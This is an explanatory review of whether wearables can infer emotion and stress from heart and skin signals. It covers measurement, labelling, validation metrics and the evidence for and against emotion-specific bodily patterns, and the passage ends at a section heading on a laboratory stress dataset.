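# Inferring emotion from physiological signals for mental well-being monitoring: evidence, validity and privacy

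## What wearables measure and how emotion is inferred from it

Physiological emotion recognition is the attempt to infer how a person feels from bodily signals, such as the pulse or sweat gland activity. Researchers have recorded the electrical behaviour of the skin in studies of emotion and mental strain since 1879, as Posada-Quintero and Chon note in *Innovations in Electrodermal Activity Data Collection and Signal Processing* (2020). Watches, rings and wristbands now carry the sensors, and machine-learning models, which learn rules from examples, use the recordings to estimate stress, mood or emotion. Manufacturers shipped 534.6 million wearables in 2024, according to market figures cited by Bulbul, Irfan and colleagues (2026) in *Wearable-Based Emotion Recognition Using Electrocardiogram and Galvanic Skin Response and Instrumentation Audit*, a review of 48 studies.

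Wearables are attractive for monitoring mental well-being because a wristband records continuously without the wearer having to answer questions. The usual way to follow feelings in daily life is ecological momentary assessment (EMA), in which people answer short questionnaires several times a day. EMA interrupts what people are doing, leaves the hours between prompts unobserved, and depends on their willingness to answer. Bulbul and colleagues hope that passive monitoring will allow earlier help, for instance by warning carers of people with dementia before agitation sets in.

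A wearable's stress score is the result of four steps. For example, a woman may be laughing with an old friend over coffee when her watch shows a stress score of 80 out of 100. First, her heart speeds up and her breathing becomes irregular as she talks. Second, a sensor converts this change into a signal, which in most watches is the amount of light that comes back from the skin. Third, software computes features from the signal, such as her average heart rate over the past few minutes. Finally, a formula or trained model turns the features into a claim about how she feels. That claim can be wrong even when the first three steps are correct, because the watch measures her circulation rather than her state of mind.

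### How nerves drive the heart and the sweat glands

The autonomic nervous system regulates the heart, sweat glands, blood vessels and other organs without deliberate control. Its sympathetic branch readies the body for effort and speeds the heart up. Its parasympathetic branch, which reaches the heart through the vagus nerve, slows the heart down. In guidelines for the Society for Psychophysiological Research, Quigley, Gianaros and colleagues (2024), in *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies*, write the average time between heartbeats at rest as a sum:

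beat interval = intrinsic interval + sympathetic change + parasympathetic change + interaction of the two + remainder

The intrinsic interval is the time there would be between heartbeats if no nerve signals reached the heart. For a typical 40-year-old it is about 600 milliseconds (ms), or 100 beats a minute. At rest, sympathetic nerves shorten it by 35 ms and parasympathetic nerves lengthen it by much more, 280 ms, which gives an interval of 845 ms, or 71 beats a minute.

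A heart can therefore speed up in more than one way. Suppose the conversation shortens the woman's interval by 100 ms. Her parasympathetic effect may have dropped from 280 to 180 ms, her sympathetic effect may have grown from 35 to 135 ms, or both may have changed by smaller amounts. The two branches often change in opposite directions, but they can also rise or fall together. Quigley and colleagues point to experiments in which people reached similar heart rates on the same task through different combinations of sympathetic and parasympathetic change. Heart rate alone is thus not enough to tell which branch acted or why.

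Skin conductance reflects only the sympathetic branch of the autonomic nervous system, according to *Integrating Biosignals Measurement in Virtual Reality Environments for Anxiety Detection*. The sweat glands that matter most for this measurement are densest on the palms and soles.

### From reflected light to heart rate variability

Most watches and rings measure the pulse optically through the skin, a method called photoplethysmography (PPG). A small light shines into the tissue, and a detector measures how much returns. Each heartbeat sends a wave of blood through the vessels, which makes the returning light dip and recover. Software marks the same point on each dip, and the time between consecutive marks is one beat interval. Dividing 60,000 by this interval in milliseconds gives the heart rate in beats per minute.

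Heartbeats are easier to time from an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the body, than from a PPG wave. An ECG has a sharp spike at each beat, while a PPG wave has a rounded peak, and its shape changes with movement and with the stiffness and width of the blood vessels. Skin colour also affects the shape when the sensor uses green light, as many wearables do. Quigley and colleagues therefore recommend the ECG wherever it is practical.

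Heart rate variability (HRV) is the variation in the time between successive heartbeats. The measure that matters most for wearables is the root mean square of successive differences, or RMSSD. For N intervals I₁ to I_N it is:

RMSSD = √{ [(I₂ − I₁)² + (I₃ − I₂)² + … + (I_N − I_N₋₁)²] / (N − 1) }

If the watch detects five beats, at 0, 800, 1,650, 2,460 and 3,300 ms, the four intervals between them are 800, 850, 810 and 840 ms. The differences between neighbouring intervals are 50, −40 and 30 ms. Their squares are 2,500, 1,600 and 900, the mean of the squares is 1,667, and its square root is about 41 ms. The average interval is 825 ms, so the heart rate is about 73 beats per minute.

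If the sensor misses the third beat, the intervals become 800, 1,660 and 840 ms, and RMSSD rises from 41 to about 840 ms. Using only five beats exaggerates the effect, and *An Overview of Heart Rate Variability Metrics and Norms* (Shaffer and Ginsberg, 2017) gives five minutes as the conventional minimum recording. But Quigley and colleagues warn that even in a two-minute recording, one missed beat can inflate HRV estimates several-fold. The same error would barely change the average heart rate.

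RMSSD has a physiological meaning because breathing changes heart rate. Breathing in reduces parasympathetic activity, which speeds up the heart, and breathing out restores it, which slows the heart again. The parasympathetic branch acts within about a beat, fast enough to follow each breath. The sympathetic branch is slower, but estimates of its delay differ. Quigley and colleagues put it at around 1.7 seconds, and Shaffer and Ginsberg at more than five. The beat-to-beat differences that RMSSD measures therefore come mostly from parasympathetic activity, so a low RMSSD suggests that this activity has decreased.

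In *Guidelines for rigor and reproducibility of heart rate variability*, Carter, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) reject heart rate variability (HRV) as a specific marker of sympathetic activity or of a "balance" between the sympathetic and parasympathetic branches of the nervous system. They urge caution even about reading it as general parasympathetic "tone". Their position removes the most common justification for equating low HRV with stress.

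Talking, as the woman did over coffee, also disturbs HRV because it breaks up the rhythm of breathing. Quigley and colleagues advise researchers not to compare periods of speech with periods of silence unless they have a non-stressful speaking period to compare against. A watch that scores every hour of the day has no such control, so it may well have picked up that the woman was talking.

### Sweat as a slow level and brief responses

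Electrodermal activity (EDA) is the change in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweat glands. A device passes a tiny current between two electrodes and measures conductance in microsiemens (µS). According to Posada-Quintero and Chon, researchers for many years averaged the values over a period. Later work separated the signal into two parts, which *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes as a slowly drifting skin conductance level and brief skin conductance responses on top of it.

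Suppose the conductance level has drifted from 2.0 to 2.6 µS over ten minutes. A waiter then drops a tray, and within a few seconds conductance climbs to 2.9 µS before falling back. The level is 2.6 µS, and the response has an amplitude of 0.3 µS. From many such responses, software can compute how many occur per minute, their amplitude, how fast they rise and how long they take to recover.

In a laboratory, a researcher who knows when a picture appeared can look for a response one to five seconds later. In daily life, the time of the trigger is seldom known, and *Mutual Information between EDA and EEG in Multiple Cognitive Tasks* notes that some responses have no identifiable trigger. Electrodes on the fingers generally give a better signal than electrodes on the wrist because fingers have more sweat glands, but few people will wear them there all day.

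### Other causes of the same changes

Sweat glands mainly cool the body. *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment*, a review of devices that estimate whether someone is too hot or too cold, counts 30 studies that used EDA for this purpose, half of them with a research wristband called the Empatica E4. Emotion researchers use the same wristband and signal, also sampled four times a second. *Wearable-Based Affect Recognition* names humidity, temperature and physical activity as strong influences on EDA, so the response to heat that thermal comfort researchers measure is noise for researchers trying to infer emotion.

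Heart rate and HRV also change for reasons other than emotion. Movement raises heart rate and shakes the sensor. Standing up lowers parasympathetic firing and raises sympathetic firing, so getting up to hug a friend changes the reading even before any emotion does. HRV varies with time of day because sleep, body temperature and daily rhythms all alter it. Quigley and colleagues cite a figure that the passage between waking and sleep can account for 30 to 40 per cent of the standard deviation of beat intervals across 24 hours. Illness can raise or lower HRV. Shaffer and Ginsberg report links between inflammation and low power in the very slow components of HRV, while some heart rhythm disorders raise HRV, so a high value does not guarantee good health.

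The evidence for caffeine, the cause most people would name first, is weaker than its reputation suggests. Quigley and colleagues consider caffeine, alcohol and food plausible influences on heart rate and HRV, but find that systematic evidence on their effects, including how long they last, is lacking. They still advise researchers to record what participants consume. The coffee on the table may have contributed to the stress score of 80, but nobody could say how much.

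### What counts as a feeling

Affect is a general term for how a person feels at a given moment, including mood, emotion and felt stress. Researchers often describe it by valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and arousal, which is how activated or calm the person is. Someone laughing is high in arousal and pleasant in valence. Someone in a panic is just as high in arousal, but the feeling is unpleasant. Contentment and boredom are both low in arousal but differ in valence.

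The alternative is to sort feelings into discrete emotions, often the six that the psychologist Paul Ekman treated as basic: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Researchers dispute whether each has its own bodily pattern. Bulbul and colleagues define an emotion as a short response to an event or thought, and stress as a longer bodily and mental response to demanding conditions. Makers of watches that update a "stress" score every few minutes use the word for something much briefer. Psychologists usually take mood, the prevailing emotional state, to last longer than an emotion and to depend less on any one event.

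EDA tracks arousal but gives little information about valence. Bulbul and colleagues and *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* (Zaehringer, Jennen-Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) agree on this. Heart signals may carry some information about valence, though Bulbul and colleagues say only "to some extent". This limited information about valence is the most likely explanation for the odd reading in the café. The watch detected that her body was activated, but the label "stressed" also assumed that the feeling was unpleasant, which no sensor had measured.

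Arousal can mean either a person's own rating of how activated they feel or a bodily quantity such as skin conductance, and the two may not match.

### Three kinds of label

To train a model, researchers need recordings paired with labels. A label is whatever the dataset treats as the true emotional state, and it has three common sources.

The easiest way to label the data is by the emotion the stimulus was meant to evoke. Everyone who watched the comedy clip gets the label "amused", including those who found it tedious, and the label stays fixed for the whole clip although amusement comes and goes.

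Self-reports come closer to what a person feels. In DEAP, a widely used public dataset, 32 people watched 40 music videos and rated each one on scales that included valence and arousal. But each rating covers a whole video, and people differ in how they use a scale, what they notice about themselves and what they are willing to admit. In daily life, self-reports usually come from ecological momentary assessment (EMA), where people can also miss prompts or misremember how they felt. More frequent ratings would help with the timing, but they interrupt the feeling being rated, and *Emotion Recognition from Peripheral Physiological Signals (2026)*, a review of 386 papers, cautions that continuous rating must not overwhelm participants.

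Observers can supply the label instead. For another public dataset, AMIGOS, 40 people watched videos on camera, and an outside panel later rated their valence and arousal from their faces. The participants also rated themselves. Observers can rate every moment without disturbing anyone, but they are rating expressions, so they can mistake a polite smile for pleasure or hidden distress for calm.

Studies of emotion suppression show how far observer ratings, self-reports and stimulus labels can diverge. Zaehringer and colleagues describe experiments in which people tried not to show their reaction to something unpleasant. Their sympathetic activity rose, but they reported the same feelings as people who had no such instruction. An observer would have seen less emotion, even though the reported feelings and the stimulus were the same. The sympathetic response may not be reliable, however. Zaehringer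 and colleagues pooled 78 studies of emotion regulation and found that the effects of suppression on heart, skin and similar measures were small on average and very inconsistent. A model trained on any one of these labels will learn to predict that label, and more evidence is needed to show that it is predicting emotion.

### Does the score mean what its name implies?

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. A valid stress score should rise when other good measures of stress rise, and should not respond to other changes, such as in room temperature or in how much the wearer is enjoying the company. Wearables have difficulty meeting the second requirement. A score that rises as much during a happy reunion as during an argument might be a decent measure of bodily arousal, but it would still be a poor measure of stress.

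A model that accurately classifies stress from heart rate variability (HRV) may not be detecting stress. Earlier versions of the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard laboratory procedure in which volunteers give a speech to a panel, compared people's HRV while they stood and spoke with their HRV while they sat quietly. Quigley and colleagues object that posture and speech each change HRV even without stress. A model could therefore separate the two conditions perfectly by detecting whether a person was standing.

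Accuracy figures also need a baseline. Suppose a model examines 100 five-minute windows, of which 20 carry the label "stressed". It flags 25 windows and is right about 15 of them. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 15/25, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of stressed windows it catches, is 15/20, or 0.75. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

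The model's accuracy is 85 per cent, only slightly better than the 80 per cent that a program would reach by never flagging stress. That program would have an F1 score of 0. A program that flags every window scores 0.33, so the model's 0.67 is a clear improvement. But if 50 of the 100 windows were stressed, flagging every window would give a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so a model with that score would do no better than flagging everything. An F1 score is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without the class balance or the score from guessing. When researchers classify several emotions, they often compute F1 for each and average the results, and the average needs the same context.

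A model's accuracy can depend on whether its training data includes the people it is tested on. Suppose Ana's heart beats 55 times a minute at rest and 70 under stress, and Ben's beats 75 and 90. A simple model labels each new window of data by finding the nearest example in its training data. If researchers shuffle all the windows and hold some back for testing, both people appear in the training and test data. The model then labels every test window correctly, because rates near 55 or 75 mean calm and rates near 70 or 90 mean stressed. But if the same model is used on Chloe, whose heart rate is 68 at rest and 78 under stress, it mislabels every window, because her calm windows are nearest to Ana's stressed ones and her stressed windows are nearest to Ben's calm ones.

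The leave-one-subject-out test measures how well a model works on people whose data it has never seen. With four participants, researchers train the model on three, test it on the fourth, and repeat until each person has been left out once, then average the four scores. If the result is poor, researchers can measure each person against their own resting values. They can also train a personal model on labelled data from the person who will use it, but that person has to provide the labels.

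Few of the 48 studies that Bulbul and colleagues reviewed tested their models on new people. For DREAMER, a dataset of 23 people watching film clips, the reviewers list arousal accuracies of 0.83 in one study and 0.98 in another, but warn that such figures are not comparable because the studies divided the data and defined the classes differently. Even when a model is tested on people left out of its training data, the device, the room and the film clips stay the same. All 48 studies took their test data from the same collections as their training data, and Bulbul and colleagues call the lack of tests on fully independent data, such as recordings from a different device, a clear gap in the literature.

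## Do emotions have distinct bodily patterns? A meta-analysis of 202 studies

Testing a model on new people and devices can show whether a pattern it has learned carries over, but this is no help if there is no pattern to learn. Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about whether each emotion has its own bodily pattern. A watch with good enough sensors could distinguish a happy reunion from an argument if joy and anger each changed the body in their own way. Otherwise, it would need information from somewhere other than the heart and skin.

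### The dispute since William James

In 1884 the psychologist William James proposed that an emotion is the feeling of changes in one's own body. In his account, sensing one's racing heart is part of the fear itself, whereas the common view is that fear makes the heart race. His proposal seems to require a different bodily state for each emotion, an idea often credited to him. But Kreibig (2010), in *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion*, points out that James also expected bodily responses to differ from person to person, with just "enough functional resemblance" for their fears to share a name.

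In 1927, the physiologist Walter Cannon argued that the autonomic nervous system was too slow and too crude to produce an organised pattern for each emotion. He thought that its sympathetic branch acted as a whole or not at all, but later physiologists disproved this. Kreibig explains that each organ has its own sympathetic and parasympathetic pathways, with very little cross-talk. The nerves could therefore produce a different pattern for each emotion, though this does not show that they do.

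Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) contrast two modern positions in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* Supporters of the "fingerprint" hypothesis expect anger to produce a recognisable autonomic pattern in different people and situations. The pattern may vary somewhat, as a real fingerprint varies with pressure and sweat, but it should still be specific to anger. Supporters attribute larger differences to poor measurement, weak laboratory procedures or people holding back their feelings.

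Supporters of the "population" hypothesis compare an emotion to a biological species, which is a collection of differing individuals. Episodes of anger then belong together because people group them under one idea, and their bodily patterns may have little in common. The most developed version is the theory of constructed emotion by Lisa Feldman Barrett, one of the two senior researchers behind the meta-analysis. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* (Hoemann, Khan and colleagues, 2020) describes the brain's main task, under this theory, as managing the body's energy. The brain uses past experience to predict what the body will need next, adjust the heart and other organs in advance, and make sense of the sensations that follow, for instance as anger. Shouting in anger takes more energy than brooding in silence, so the two should look different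 in a heart recording. Smiling in anger, however, might look much like smiling in happiness.

### Consistency and specificity

A bodily change is consistent if it occurs in most episodes of an emotion, and specific if it does not occur in other emotions. Suppose researchers record 100 episodes of anger and 100 of fear, and heart rate rises in 90 of each. The rise is consistent in anger but not specific to it. A model that labels every rise "anger" correctly identifies 90 of the 100 anger episodes, a recall of 0.90, but it also mislabels 90 fear episodes as anger, so its precision is 0.50.

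Now suppose that the fingers cool in 10 of the angry episodes and in none of the fearful ones. Cooling is specific to anger but not consistent. A model that relies on it is always right when it labels an episode as anger (a precision of 1), but it misses nine in ten angry episodes (a recall of 0.10). A useful classifier needs a change, or a combination of changes, that is both consistent and specific.

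### Pooling six decades of experiments

Siegel and colleagues searched for English-language articles published from 1950 to 2013 and coded 644 studies in detail. They kept 202 according to their abstract, or 204 according to their flowchart. Each of these studies tried to evoke an emotion in a laboratory, measured at least one autonomic response in healthy adults, and compared it with a baseline recorded beforehand. The coders excluded 195 studies from which they could not extract an effect, 183 that used a neutral task instead of a baseline for comparison, and others that told participants to control their feelings.

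The remaining studies supplied 739 effects from 8,443 people. Anger accounts for 286 of the effects and disgust for only 51. Stress was not a category. The coders assigned a procedure labelled "stress" in the original study to an emotion such as anger only if other researchers consistently used the same task to provoke that emotion, and otherwise left it out. The meta-analysis therefore does not directly test whether stress, the state that wearables most often score, has its own bodily pattern.

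The size of an effect is the average change from baseline in units of standard deviation:

d = (mean during the emotion − mean at baseline) / standard deviation

If heart rate averages 70 beats a minute at baseline and 75 during an anger task, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.5.

Many studies measured several things in the same people, such as heart rate and blood pressure. Treating these as independent results would count the same people twice. Siegel and colleagues therefore used a multilevel model, which splits each observed effect into four parts:

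observed effect = overall mean + deviation of the study + deviation of the measure within the study + sampling error

They fitted one such model to each emotion, gave larger studies more weight, and estimated a separate average for each bodily measure.

They also calculated heterogeneity, the extent to which studies differ by more than chance. For k effects, a statistic called Q adds up the weighted squared distances of the effects from their average. Chance alone would make Q about k − 1. The share of the variability that chance does not explain is:

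I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

For heart rate in anger, k was 86 and Q was 243, so I² is (243 − 85) / 243, or 65 per cent. For heart rate in fear, I² was 83 per cent. Heart rate does rise on average in fear, but the average poorly predicts what any one study found.

### What the body did in each emotion

The table gives the average changes for the measures closest to what wearables record, and for breathing rate and blood pressure. "Neutral" refers to material meant to evoke no emotion, "n.s." means the estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero, and a dash means there were fewer than four samples.

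| | Heart rate | HRV | Skin conductance level | Skin conductance responses | Breathing rate | Systolic blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52 | −0.18 (n.s.) | 0.19 (n.s.) | 0.45 | 1.47 | 0.66 |
| Fear | 0.49 | 0.45 (n.s.) | 0.19 (n.s.) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Disgust | 0.07 (n.s.) | 0.09 (n.s.) | 0.25 | 0.48 | – | – |
| Happiness | 0.33 | 0.19 (n.s.) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.37 (n.s.) |
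| Sadness | 0.36 | −0.02 (n.s.) | 0.18 (n.s.) | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Neutral | 0.21 (n.s.) | −0.09 (n.s.) | −0.13 (n.s.) | 0.15 (n.s.) | −0.09 (n.s.) | 0.32 |

Siegel and colleagues found that emotions change the body, but none of the changes was specific to one emotion. Of the 35 combinations of emotion and measure with enough data, 22 showed a reliable average change. Skin conductance responses rose by about half a standard deviation in all five emotions, and heart rate rose about as much in happiness as in sadness. The largest change was faster breathing in anger, but that estimate came from only five samples, and breathing also sped up in fear.

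HRV, which many stress scores depend on, did not change reliably in any emotion. Each of those estimates comes from nine samples or fewer, so the meta-analysis could have missed a modest effect. Still, six decades of laboratory work gave little reason to expect HRV to identify an emotion.

In 16 of the 35 combinations, heterogeneity accounted for at least 30 per cent of the variability. That count may be slightly off, because the published table is inconsistent in places. For diastolic blood pressure in fear, for example, it lists an I² of 91 per cent but a Q of only 6.7 for ten samples, which is lower than chance would produce. The figures for skin conductance responses in sadness, including the confidence interval, are identical to those for anger and may be a copying error. The percentages in the abstract also differ somewhat from those in the results section. These problems don't affect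 the main finding, because the average changes overlap so much.

Siegel and colleagues tested whether differences in method explain why studies disagree, as supporters of fingerprints would expect. They looked at the type of participants, how experimenters evoked the emotion, and several signs of study quality. No group of these factors explained more than 5 per cent of the variance in any emotion tested, and disgust had too few studies to test. This weakens the methodological explanation but does not rule it out, because the original articles seldom reported how strongly participants felt the emotion. The coders therefore could not check whether stronger feelings produce clearer patterns.

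Publication bias could also have distorted the averages, since journals prefer studies that find an effect. Siegel and colleagues corrected for it in two ways, and the results do not fully agree. One method fills in studies that seem to be missing from a lopsided distribution. It cut the average effect for fear from 0.40 to 0.14 but raised the one for anger from 0.48 to 0.62, although the abstract mentions only reductions. The other method assumes that studies with effects near zero are less likely to be published. Under a severe version of that assumption, every average shrank, with anger falling from 0.51 to 0.35, happiness from 0.32 to 0.18 and sadness from 0.30 to 0.14.

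### A classifier that did no better than answering "anger"

A combination of measures might identify an emotion even if no single measure does. Anger might raise both heart rate and blood pressure, for instance, while fear raises only heart rate. Siegel and colleagues tested this with multivariate pattern classification. For each of the 15 possible pairs among the five emotions and the neutral condition, they trained a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two groups. They then combined the 15 into one classifier, trained it on nine tenths of the cases, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every case had been in a test set.

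The classifier labelled 76 of 241 cases correctly, or 31.5 per cent. Picking one of six categories at random would give about 17 per cent. But 75 of the cases were anger, so labelling every case "anger" would have given 31.1 per cent, one fewer correct case than the classifier.

The bodily measures did, however, carry a little information that overall accuracy does not show. The classifier found 61 per cent of the anger cases, 33 per cent of the sadness cases and 28 per cent of the disgust cases, but only 13 per cent of the happiness cases, 11 per cent of the fear cases and 7 per cent of the neutral cases. Average recall across the six categories was 25 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for always answering "anger". Of the 37 fear cases, the classifier recognised only four and labelled 11 as anger.

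This was also a hard test. Each case was the average result of a whole study, so the classifier had no recordings from individuals. More than half the values were missing because few studies measured everything, and Siegel and colleagues filled the gaps with the kind of algorithm that film services use to predict viewers' ratings. A model with complete recordings from individuals could do better, and some have. The paper mentions two experiments, from 2010 and 2013, in which classifiers separated emotions successfully. Both used the same music and films, but the two classifiers relied on different patterns.

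*Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* gives a reason to be cautious about such successes. Researchers usually start with fixed categories, choose clips that should separate them as clearly as possible, train a classifier on those labels, and treat its success as evidence of a biological signature. But a classifier only has to place an episode closer to one category's average than to another's, and that average may match no actual episode, just as no household contains the average 3.13 people. This would not matter to someone who only wants a working classifier if the same averages held in other studies, but the two experiments with the same music and films suggest that they may not.

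### The case for distinct patterns

Kreibig reviewed 134 publications and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the autonomic response is considerably specific if researchers distinguish subtypes of each emotion. Heart rate rises in one proposed subtype of sadness and falls in another. If it rose by five beats per minute in half the studies of sadness and fell by five in the other half, a meta-analysis that pooled them would show no average change and high heterogeneity, and would hide two clear patterns.

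This is a serious objection to pooling, and high heterogeneity alone does not rebut it. But Kreibig's method was weaker. Siegel and colleagues object that she reported the most common direction of change for each emotion without weighting studies by size or estimating how much they varied. Subtypes also risk making the fingerprint hypothesis too easy to defend. If every result that doesn't fit can become a new subtype, the hypothesis predicts much the same variety as the population hypothesis. The population hypothesis is also too easy to defend, because it allows for both no pattern and a pattern that holds only on average. The meta-analysis is therefore a better test of fingerprints than of populations, and Siegel and colleagues concede that few studies varied the situation enough to test their own theory directly.

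The psychologist Gerhard Stemmler argues that emotions should have different bodily patterns because they serve different goals, and the body has to prepare differently for each. This preparation begins before any movement, and experimenters have recorded it even in paralysed animals. In 2004 Stemmler published a meta-analysis of fear and anger, a demanding comparison because both are unpleasant and highly activated. Kreibig reports that it found considerable specificity, whereas Siegel and colleagues describe its result as some consistency amid substantial variation. In their own, larger collection, where fear and anger supplied 397 of the 739 effects, Siegel and colleagues found no consistent or specific difference between the two emotions.

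However, the meta-analysis had few samples of some of the measures that Stemmler and others consider most important. One is total peripheral resistance, the resistance of the blood vessels throughout the body. The meta-analysis had eight samples of it for anger and only one for fear, so it could not compare the two emotions on this measure. Even if total peripheral resistance does separate them, it would be of little use to a watch owner, because researchers calculate it from laboratory recordings of heart function.

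Another objection, from the psychologist Robert Levenson, is that laboratory procedures such as showing still pictures are too weak to produce a full emotion, and that clear patterns may emerge only in real life. Siegel and colleagues excluded all recordings from daily life, so their data cannot settle this.

Some later work still favours distinct patterns. In *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, healthy older adults watched film clips meant to evoke five emotions, and certain recurring autonomic states clustered in some clips more than in others. Everyone saw the clips in the same order, though, so tiredness may have contributed. *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults* (2023) describes a broader division, with sympathetic activity dominating in fear and anger, and parasympathetic activity in relief, contentment and sadness. This claim is more cautious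 than one pattern per emotion, but a device for monitoring mental well-being that relied on it could confuse a sad person with a contented one.

### Heart changes in daily life

Hoemann and colleagues studied this question outside the laboratory. Three of them, including Barrett, also worked on the meta-analysis, so this is not an independent check, but the method is very different. Fifty-two people, most of them students, wore heart and movement sensors for eight hours a day over about 14 days. A phone app prompted them to report how they felt whenever the interval between heartbeats changed by more than about 167 ms within eight seconds. For a heart beating 70 times a minute, that could mean a rise to about 87 beats. The app sent no prompt if the person had moved substantially or changed posture in the previous 30 seconds, which excluded many heart-rate changes caused by exercise or standing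 up.

At each prompt, participants rated their valence and arousal and described their feelings in their own words. Hoemann and colleagues compared six measures of heart function in the 30 seconds before and after the heart change. An algorithm then clustered each person's episodes by their bodily changes, without using the words or ratings. Six people had too few clean recordings, which left 46 participants.

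The algorithm found 219 clusters, between three and eight per person. If each emotion had a distinct bodily pattern, participants should have used different emotion words for each cluster. Instead, they used the same word for episodes in several clusters and many different words within one cluster. One participant used "tired", "calm", "uncomfortable" and "bored" in all four of their clusters. Some bodily patterns recurred across people, but people labelled them differently, using "happy", "calm", "annoyed" and "bored" for the most common one.

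These results answer part of Levenson's objection. The feelings were real, and prompts arrived when heart activity was unusual. But participants were sitting for most of the episodes, often in class or at a desk, so terror and rage must have been rare. The rule against movement would also have excluded episodes in which someone jumped up in anger. The algorithm identified the most common bodily patterns, which need not be those that best separate emotions. A classifier trained on the participants' own words might have detected a weaker link that clustering missed.

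### Arousal may still be detectable

Siegel and colleagues asked whether emotion categories such as anger and fear have distinct bodily patterns. They left valence and arousal to a separate report, so their result does not refute arousal detection. Their data give it some support, since skin conductance responses rose reliably in every emotion but not in the neutral condition. A sensor might therefore detect that a person is emotionally aroused without identifying which emotion they feel.

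Valence looks harder to infer. The meta-analysis found similar rises in heart rate for happiness (0.33) and sadness (0.36), which suggests that heart rate is not a simple sign of pleasantness, although Zaehringer and colleagues describe it as specific to valence. Positive emotions may be especially difficult to identify. A meta-analysis by Behnke and colleagues, cited in *Attachment-Related Differences in Emotion Regulation in Adults*, found that these emotions had weak and highly variable autonomic effects, or none, and could not be told apart.

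Self-rated arousal was not clearly linked to bodily patterns either in the daily-life study by Hoemann and colleagues. Arousal ratings differed between bodily clusters in only four of the 46 people, and valence ratings in two, while chance alone would produce about two for each. However, the analysis did not include skin conductance, and it had no ordinary calm moments for comparison because every episode began with a large change in heart rate.

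*The machine can say it but cannot hear it* (2026) suggests that part of what looks like arousal is a response to striking events. In the experiment, a machine conveyed events such as an explosion, panic and a miscarriage to participants. Compared with a control period of similar activity, skin conductance responded strongly to the explosion (a standardised effect of 1.23) and moderately to panic and to an aggressive bystander. It did not respond to the miscarriage, and neither skin nor heart measures responded to the messages that people found most emotionally powerful. A wearable could therefore fail to detect that a person is deeply moved.

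The choice of baseline also mattered. When the researchers compared the same recordings with passive rest, five of the six patterns seemed to raise skin conductance. Siegel and colleagues also measured all their effects against a baseline, so some of the changes in their table may come from paying attention or doing a task. For example, systolic blood pressure rose by 0.32 even in the neutral condition.

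*Basic emotions or constructed emotions* (van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2025) describes the wider dispute as ongoing. Some researchers still look for signs of particular emotions. In *HRV-Based Recognition of Complex Emotions* (November 2025), total HRV power fell during "positive" sadness but did not change reliably during "negative" sadness. The comparison included only nine people, with large differences between them, so the result is at most a reason for further study. Other researchers make a more limited claim. *Understanding emotional and behavioural responses through physiological signal analysis* (2026), a study of a live theatre performance, treats heart rate and skin conductance as signs of activation rather than specific emotions.

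Koppold, Lonsdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Intraindividual Variability Matters*, revisited the dispute with data from two samples, of 695 and 64 people. They used representational similarity analysis to test whether events that felt alike to a person also produced similar bodily responses, as the fingerprint hypothesis predicts. As their title indicates, they concluded that variation within a person matters for how closely arousal and valence correspond to bodily responses.

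A person may also have bodily patterns of emotion that do not hold for everyone. Siegel and colleagues consider it a real possibility that someone has several repeatable kinds of anger, each with its own bodily pattern, which a model trained on that person's data might learn. The daily-life study only partly supports this idea, because bodily patterns did recur within individuals, but people did not use particular emotion words only for particular patterns.

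## How a laboratory stress classifier reaches high accuracy: the WESAD dataset

If bodily patterns of emotion differ from person to person, they should be easiest to find in repeated recordings of one individual. Picard, Vyzas and Healey (2001) took this approach with eight emotional states in *Toward Machine Emotional Intelligence*. Their best model identified the right state 81 per cent of the time, which they described as the highest rate yet reported for recognising emotion from physiology.

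### One person, eight emotions, twenty sessions

*Wearable and Automotive Systems for Affect Recognition from Physiology* (Healey, 2000) describes 20 complete sessions over 32 days, each about half an hour long, with Healey herself as the only participant. A computer voice named eight states, always in the same order: no emotion, anger, hate, grief, platonic love, romantic love, joy and reverence. She tried to feel each one for three to five minutes with the help of a mental image. For platonic love, for example, she used a childhood memory of lying in a hammock with her mother. Four sensors recorded her pulse, skin conductance, breathing and jaw muscle tension.

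The sessions produced 160 episodes, which the researchers summarised with 40 features such as average heart rate. The best method searched for the most useful features and classified 130 episodes correctly, compared with about 20 expected from guessing.

Arousal was easier to recognise than valence. Using 11 of the features, Healey's classifiers correctly labelled 80 to 88 per cent of episodes as high or low arousal. When separating pleasant from unpleasant emotions, they recognised 75 to 82 per cent of the pleasant episodes but only 50 to 53 per cent of the unpleasant ones, which is about chance level.

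The readings also varied by day. Picard and colleagues found that different emotions on the same day tended to resemble each other more than the same emotion did on different days. Suppose Healey's skin conductance was 2 µS when calm and 3 µS when angry on Monday, and 5 and 6 µS on Tuesday. Monday's anger is then closer to Monday's calm than to Tuesday's anger. Healey dealt with this by rescaling each day's skin conductance:

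rescaled value = (value − day's minimum) / (day's maximum − day's minimum)

Calm becomes 0 and anger becomes 1 on both days. But the formula uses the session's highest and lowest values, which a device giving readings during the session would not yet have.

The fixed order is a weakness of the experiment because skin conductance and other signals can drift over half an hour, so a model could partly learn how far into the session an episode came. The best model recognised reverence, which always came last, more often than any other state, in 19 of 20 episodes, though that may be a coincidence. Healey's jaw was much tenser in anger than in any other state, so some of the accuracy may have come from how she expressed an emotion. She cautioned that nobody could be certain how well such acted episodes correspond to real ones.

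### Fifteen people and a staged interview

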